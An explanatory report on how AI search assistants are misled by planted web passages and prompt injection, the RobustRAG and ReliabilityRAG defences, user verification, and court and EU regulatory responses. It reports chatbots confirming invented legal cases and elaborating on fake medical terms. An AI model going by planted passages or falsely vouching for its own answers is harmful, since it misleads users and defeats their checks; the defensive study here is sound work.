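Developers who can't tell which passages are false can still limit how much any one passage affects the final answer. Xiang and colleagues' method, RobustRAG, has the model answer the question from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so a planted passage can corrupt only the answer drawn from it. The simplest version chooses the final answer by vote. If a passage contains nothing relevant, the model answers "I don't know", which isn't counted.

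Suppose a search for the cause of TechCorp's shortfall returns ten passages, including two planted to blame the chief executive's health. The AI's answer depends on how many of the eight genuine passages address the question.

| Honest passages that give the right cause | Honest passages with nothing relevant | Planted passages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 2 | Right answer wins 8 to 2 |
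| 3 | 5 | 2 | Right answer wins 3 to 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | Tie |
| 0 | 8 | 2 | Planted answer wins 2 to 0 |

In the last case the only passages on the subject are planted, so isolating them doesn't help. Xiang and colleagues accept this limit and argue that a person with the same passages would do no better. But a person might notice that only two obscure pages mention the story and suspend judgement. A system can imitate this by requiring a minimum number of votes, though it would then also reject a true story that only one local newspaper had reported.

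A developer can prove that a vote is safe if the right answer's lead among the honest passages is larger than the number of planted ones. Suppose five of the eight honest passages give the right answer and three repeat an old rumour. The lead is two, so two planted passages that support the rumour can force a tie.

Open-ended answers rarely match word for word, so RobustRAG can also count keywords. It keeps a keyword that appears in at least a fifth of the answers, or in at least three answers if there are more than fifteen. With ten answers the threshold is two, which filters out a false cause planted in one passage but keeps one planted in two, along with the true cause. The model then writes its final answer from an alphabetical list of the remaining keywords that doesn't show how often each appeared. Raising the fraction to three tenths would remove the false cause, but also genuine details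 that only two passages mention.

With one planted passage out of ten, the Llama 2 model that had fallen to 9% on RealtimeQA got 64% right with keyword counting. For 34% of the questions, the researchers could prove that no single planted passage, whatever it contained, would make the answer wrong. When five of the ten passages were planted, they could give no such guarantee for any question. RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as ordinary retrieval.

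Isolating passages also loses answers that depend on more than one of them. If one article gives TechCorp's revenue and another gives the forecast, neither alone shows that the company fell short. Xiang and colleagues' method can put passages into groups of three, which removed a seven-point loss of accuracy in one test. But ten passages then make only four groups, and two planted passages in different groups would control half the votes.

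The system in *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps more of the honest text. It also starts with a separate answer from each passage, but it then checks every pair of answers for contradictions and looks for the largest set of passages that don't contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it picks the one with higher-ranked pages. The model then reads the chosen passages together. Ten passages require 45 comparisons. In the first case above, the system would keep the eight honest passages.

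The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini when given ten passages, the top one of which could contain a prompt injection. The first test used short factual questions, and the second asked for biographies, which a language model scored from 0 to 100.

| Method | Questions, no attack | Questions, attack | Biographies, no attack | Biographies, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.6% | 31.2% | 81.0 | 65.6 |
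| RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 61.2 | 60.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 80.1 | 77.9 |

RobustRAG makes biographies much worse even when nobody is attacking, whereas ReliabilityRAG barely lowers their quality. ReliabilityRAG's main mathematical guarantee assumes that at most a fifth of the passages are planted and that the contradiction detector rarely makes mistakes. The detector scores about 91% on an ordinary test but 70% on deliberately hard examples. The method also discards passages with nothing relevant, so it would keep both planted passages in the last case above. Because it relies on contradictions, it might well miss the made-up performance measure that Luo and colleagues planted, which no legitimate page mentioned.

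Neither method covers a research agent that uses one page to decide what to search for next. Luo and colleagues designed a labelling method for such agents, but an attacker can exploit a gap in it by planting the same idea on several sites.

### When one remedy weakens another

Semantic entropy becomes less useful once an assistant can search. A model that is unsure about TechCorp may give several different causes from memory, and the developer will see the spread as a warning. If the model first retrieves a planted page, all ten answers will probably repeat the page's false claim and the score will fall to zero. Asking again after a fresh search would help only if the new search found different pages.

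Removing copies before a vote strengthens both methods, because ten reprints then get one vote. But it also reduces the apparent support for true claims. A true agency report printed in ten newspapers also gets only one vote, so two planted pages that don't resemble each other could outvote it. Developers can respond by requiring two independent sources, which protects users from planted claims but also withholds true claims that have only one source. Such claims are common in subjects that few pages cover.

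Abstention has another drawback when sources are planted. Lee and Kim gave Qwen2.5-72B six planted passages, two that supported the right answer and two others. Its share of right answers fell from 46.7% to 18.9%. It gave the planted answer to only 21.2% of the questions, but it declined to answer 36.0%, up from 20.4%. Declining is better than repeating a falsehood, but a company that wanted to suppress a true story about itself might be satisfied with "I don't know", and a more cautious model would make the story easier to suppress.

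Because of these conflicts, the right settings depend on what the system is used for. A system that answers questions about medicine doses can reasonably reject single-source claims and often decline to answer, but the same system would be useless to somebody looking for a good brunch.

### What have companies put into their products?

For most of these methods, companies reveal too little for outsiders to know which products use them. Google says its spam protections are very effective at keeping scams out of AI Overviews, but Aurascape found planted support phone numbers in them.

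The evidence about abstention is somewhat better. Anthropic's "net score" for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that the company takes wrong guesses into account when it evaluates the model, but not how it trains the model. The February 2026 experiment, by a group outside Anthropic and Google that includes OpenAI researchers, confirms that Claude Opus 4.5 declines to answer far more often than Gemini 3 Pro. It doesn't show whether training, instructions or something else causes the difference.

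OpenAI Deep Research hardly ever cited user-generated pages in the Cornell Tech test. It may filter them out, but a search engine that ranks them lower would have the same effect.

Independent tests of defences against planted material are scarce, even in the laboratory. Of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed, 14 tested any defence, and in eight of those the defence relied on prompts or on surface features of the text. Hardly any studies let the attacker learn about the defence and adapt to it, as a scammer with a profitable phone number would. None of the studies tested a commercial research product end to end, so it is unclear how well these products' defences work.

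## What can users, institutions and the law do?

Even with these defences, people who use AI assistants have to check some answers themselves. How much checking is worthwhile depends mainly on how much harm an error could do.

### A checking routine

In the table, each row adds a step to the row above it.

| What an error would cost | What to do | What can still slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing, such as a wrong age for an actor | Nothing | Everything |
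| Some money or embarrassment, such as a news story the user will pass on | Open the cited page and find the passage | Honest errors and planted claims on that page |
| A lot of money or other people's trust, such as a figure for a board meeting | Also find a source that didn't copy the first | Context that both sources leave out |
| Health, legal rights or a published conclusion | Also read the original study, judgment or contract | Errors in the original |

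To check an AI's claim against the source passage, a user can compare the number, who said it, when, and any qualification such as "in one trial". Someone who looks up TechCorp's revenue in the article will probably see the missed forecast next to it. For a support number or a login page, the safest source is one the user already has, such as the back of a bank card, because scammers plant fake numbers and login pages on otherwise respectable sites.

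Reading the original may matter most when the answer is a summary. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for checking AI answers about a document: the full text, passages picked out by software, and an explanation written by a language model. The passages and the explanations made checking faster without making it less accurate overall. When the answers were lists or summaries, people did slightly better with the full text, though that difference could be due to chance. The explanations also made people rely more on these answers.

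Few people can check every citation in a long report. Suppose that a report has 40 citations and each has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are right is

0.95^40 ≈ 0.13

On average, two of the 40 will be wrong. If exactly two are wrong and a reader checks ten at random, the first wrong one is among the 30 unchecked citations with probability 30/40, and the second is then among the remaining 29 with probability 29/39. The chance of missing both is

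(30/40) × (29/39) ≈ 0.56

The reader would have to check 27 to have a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. Real errors tend to cluster, so more than 13% of reports would be flawless, but the flawed ones would contain more errors and be easier to catch.

A few random checks are therefore a poor way to establish that a report's citations are all correct. It is better to start with the citations that the decision depends on. If there are three, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 14%, and checking them takes less than a tenth of the work of checking all 40. Random checks still help a reader decide how far to trust the rest, because a reader who finds one bad citation among ten should expect more.

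### Why asking the model again is weak evidence

Asking an assistant whether its answer is correct is not a reliable check. When Steven Schwartz did this in *Mata v. Avianca*, ChatGPT replied that an invented case was real. The model has the same gaps in its knowledge when it checks an answer as when it wrote it, and if it searches again, it may find the same planted page.

A chatbot can also confirm a claim by chance. HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT judged more than 700 claims and sometimes alternated between "true" and "false" on the same one. The D grade was based on a score 60% better than random guessing, not 60% accuracy. A user who asks only once can't tell whether the model would give the opposite verdict if asked again. Asking a different model is more useful, at least for exposing invented references, because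 two models seldom invent the same one.

Users can warn a chatbot that their question may contain false information. HIT Consultant (2025) reports that when researchers at Mount Sinai in New York put made-up medical terms into their questions, the chatbots often elaborated on them. Adding one line saying that the information in the question might be inaccurate greatly reduced this. General requests for accuracy made summaries worse in tests by Peters and Chin-Yee, so it may help to name the specific thing that could be wrong.

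### Do warnings make people check?

Most people say they sometimes check AI answers. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 1,000 regular AI users in the US, of whom only 39 said they never verified answers and 14 said they always did. The most common ways of checking were looking for more information online and reviewing the AI's sources. These self-reports are hard to reconcile with the browsing records from Pew Research Center and the Bocconi team, unless "sometimes" means very rarely.

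Companies usually respond with a warning such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which that warning made no significant difference to how medical students used the chatbot's diagnostic advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of how people respond to AI advice and finds that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of the studies, people who had learned to distrust AI as a source were still influenced by particular false claims it made. In another, with 400 participants, a disclaimer and two other measures sometimes reduced overreliance but generally did not help people tell good advice from bad.

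More specific information looks more promising. In a study that Blanchard and colleagues cite, people who read a description of where an AI system tended to fail caught more of its errors in three kinds of task. The review also found that citations reduced reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. This is consistent with Li and Aral's finding that links raise trust, because links can help people who open them and reassure those who don't.

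Showing users how uncertain a model is can make them check its answers less or agree with it more. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with an AI answer, and recorded whether they opened the links provided or searched the web. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. Without an uncertainty display, people clicked a link on 56% of questions and searched on 34%. When the display rated each step of the AI's reasoning, those figures fell to 32% and 25%. Marking uncertain words instead raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%.

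None of the displays improved accuracy, which stayed between 62% and 66%. People who saw the step-by-step ratings may have felt that the system had already done the checking. One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed said something similar about high confidence ratings: "you double-checked, you verified". Participants in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment checked far more than people ordinarily do, probably because the questions were medical and the search tools were right in front of them.

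Warren and colleagues tested confidence ratings and source labels on 5,151 people. Both slightly changed how accurate an answer seemed, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. The experiment measured only people's opinions, so it can't show whether the ratings or labels would have led anyone to check a source.

### Friction and training

Designers can also deliberately make an assistant slower or more awkward to use. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people try six such designs on short writing tasks. One required users to draft their own answer before seeing the chatbot's, and another showed the response for only 15 seconds at a time. All six increased the effort and time people spent and made them feel more ownership of the text. Effects on memory varied. The study did not measure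 fact-checking, so it is weak evidence that these designs would help people catch false claims.

The evidence for training is somewhat better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French pupils aged about 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. Two days later, the pupils used a chatbot for science problems, some with suggested prompts that left out important information. Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% for those who had not. When they used a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. However, the researchers did not randomly assign the 116 pupils to groups or test whether they checked answers against outside sources.

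Longer training doesn't fully protect people from AI errors. NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult a version of ChatGPT with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose version had none. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped.

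What people practise probably matters more than how long they train. *Althea* (2026) cites evidence that people judge claims better after learning "lateral reading", which means leaving a page to see what others say about it. It also cites a study in which people who discussed news with a persuasive AI fact-checker became more accurate immediately, but were worse at spotting falsehoods on their own four weeks later. An AI that gives verdicts may therefore be a poor way to teach people to judge claims, even if its verdicts are right.

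### What can courts, journals and broadcasters require?

Courts can require disclosure, verification or both. In 2023 Judge Brantley Starr in Texas required lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing or that a person had checked any AI-drafted text. The federal appeals court above him considered a similar rule and decided against it in 2024. Disclosure alone does little for accuracy, and lawyers already have a duty to check their filings, but a certificate might still remind them to do so before they file.

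Courts have generally treated invented cases as a lawyer's failure to check sources, not as an excusable software error. Blanchard and colleagues mention a Canadian lawyer whom a court ordered to pay costs and audit all her files after she cited cases ChatGPT had made up. In Britain, the Solicitors Regulation Authority issued a warning notice in August 2026 about AI misuse, and Slaughter and May (2026) reports that hallucinations have now reached the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal.

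It is unclear whether these penalties deter anyone. LawDistrict counted over $1.15 million in recorded fines, according to Legal Reader. That is only about $1,000 for each US case recorded since the start of 2025, and similar errors have led to anything from a warning to suspension. Recorded cases keep rising, but this may be partly because courts and opponents are looking harder. Sanctions against lawyers also don't affect people representing themselves, who account for 60% of the US cases. Access to a free case database may help them more than a fine would.

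Software that checked only whether a cited case exists would have missed nearly half of the 3,609 documented errors in LawDistrict's breakdown. Of those errors, 53% were invented cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real ones and 20% were false quotations.

The same limit applies to journals, but an automated check at submission would at least take little work. The software used in the *PNAS* audit raised roughly one false alarm per 3,000 papers, so a journal could check every submission and have an editor look at each flag. The check would still miss invented references without a DOI. A journal could require authors to supply an identifier for every source, or a copy if it has none, though this would be a burden in fields that cite archives and old books.

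Broadcasters have no authority over AI companies, so they rely on persuasion and lobbying. The EBU and BBC published a study of AI assistants, along with a toolkit that sets out what a good answer to a news question looks like and which problems developers need to fix. The EBU also campaigns for AI companies to get permission before using news content, pay a fair price for it and make its source visible. There is no good evidence yet that any of this has improved AI assistants' answers, and the improvement between the BBC's two tests came before the toolkit.

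Companies that offer a chatbot to the public should test it with ordinary users. Blanchard and colleagues cite a trial with 1,298 people in which language models working alone identified the relevant medical conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using their usual sources. A hospital that tested only the model would have badly overestimated how much it helped patients.

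### Who is liable for a false answer?

In May 2026, the Munich Regional Court rejected Google's argument that users can check AI Overviews for themselves. AI Overviews had wrongly described a publisher as running subscription scams (Vetrugno, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, 2026). Google did not correct the claims even after receiving a cease-and-desist letter, according to *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews* (Tech Newsday, 2026). The court ordered Google to stop repeating the claims or face fines of up to €250,000 per violation.

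German law had largely shielded search engines from liability for other people's pages. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the court's reasons for not extending that protection to AI Overviews: the summaries were in Google's own words, they contained claims found in none of the sources, and victims would otherwise have had no legal remedy. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI overviews are Google's own words* (2026) adds that the court rejected the argument that people can "dig deeper and verify".

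The second reason applies to hallucinations and unfaithful summaries but not to retrieval poisoning. If an AI Overview accurately repeated a planted page, the claim would have a source, so a court might find the case harder. The ruling is only a preliminary injunction from a regional court. Security Management reports that Google plans to appeal and that the company says the overwhelming majority of AI Overviews are accurate.

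American courts have not settled whether AI companies are liable for false statements their systems make about people. In 2025 a court in Georgia rejected a claim by the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely described to a journalist as accused of embezzlement. The journalist hadn't believed it, and the court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings about errors. But in July 2026 Google failed to end a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false AI statements about him, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The ruling lets the case continue but doesn't decide whether Google is liable. The trials of warnings are relevant to these cases because a disclaimer that doesn't change how people use an answer is weak evidence that they doubted it.

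A company can also be liable for what its chatbot tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible, even though the correct rule was elsewhere on its website.

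### What does European regulation require?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and lets people demand corrections. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint under it against OpenAI in 2024, after ChatGPT gave a wrong birthday for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block answers about the person but not correct the date. A second complaint, in 2025, concerned a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children.

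The birthday complaint shows that the law fits the technology poorly. A language model that is guessing a date has no entry that somebody can correct, as a database would. Making the model decline to answer, or look the date up, would be more practical than correcting it.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates the service as a whole instead of individual answers. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", the first AI chatbot to receive that status. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU* reports that ChatGPT's search feature has about 159 million monthly users in the EU, compared with the threshold of 45 million. OpenAI has until January 2027 to assess and address the service's systemic risks. It must also have the service independently audited every year and give researchers access to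 data. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU* puts the maximum fine at 6% of global annual turnover.

The designation partly settles a legal dispute over whether a service that writes its own answers, instead of listing links, is a search engine, a question Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had raised. According to CADE Project's *EU classifies ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox as very large online services*, the Commission regards ChatGPT as a hybrid that generates answers and searches the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect supervision over the coming months to answer many of the remaining questions. One is how much of the risk from hallucination falls under the designation, since a model can invent something without searching. Data access could be the most useful part of the designation,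 because it might let outsiders measure how often planted pages reach real users.

The EU's AI Act does not require answers to be true either. Article 50 requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI and to make AI-generated content identifiable, but the trials of warnings give little reason to expect that such disclosure will lead people to check more. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their training data, including where it came from and how they filtered out unsuitable sources. Those with the most capable models must also test them for serious risks and protect them against attack. The Act mentions data poisoning by name only in its rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. These rules do not normally cover an assistant that summarises the news.

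### Who should bear the cost?

One argument for leaving checks to users is that they know what is at stake. A developer can't tell whether somebody is asking about a drug dose out of curiosity or to treat a child. But if 100,000 people each spent five minutes checking the same false answer, they would spend more than 8,000 hours on an error the developer might fix once. A publisher that an AI summary wrongly calls a scam also can't protect itself this way, because its potential customers are the ones who would need to check.

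Making developers liable also has drawbacks. A company that faces a €250,000 fine has good reason to withdraw even true criticism of a business that complains. People looking for warnings about a real scam would then get a refusal. Developers would also struggle to check every page their assistants read, although their replies to the researchers who reported planted support numbers suggest that they could take complaints more seriously.

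Companies weaken their case for disclaimers when they advertise the same product as reliable. The US Federal Trade Commission has acted against some of these claims. Blanchard and colleagues mention a $193,000 penalty for DoNotPay, which had marketed its chatbot, without evidence, as equivalent to a human lawyer.

AI summaries already reduce visits to the publishers' pages that both assistants and careful users depend on. The education company Chegg and the magazine publisher Penske Media sued Google under antitrust law over the lost visits. On 30 September 2026 a US judge dismissed the suits, according to The Business Times' *Google wins dismissal of Chegg, Penske Media lawsuits over AI overviews*. He said he was not "unsympathetic" but that such harm was a matter for legislators. If publishers can't afford to keep reporting, users will have fewer independent sources to check an answer against.

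It would be reasonable for whoever can prevent an error most cheaply to pay for the harm it causes. Developers can best prevent invented claims and misreported sources. A company that deploys a chatbot can check its answers against the company's own rules, and a lawyer can look up every case in a filing. Responsibility for planted pages is harder to assign, because the person most at fault is often anonymous or abroad. Requiring developers to act once somebody has shown them a false claim would be fairer than holding them responsible for every page on the web. However, this would protect only people who discover what an assistant has said about them.
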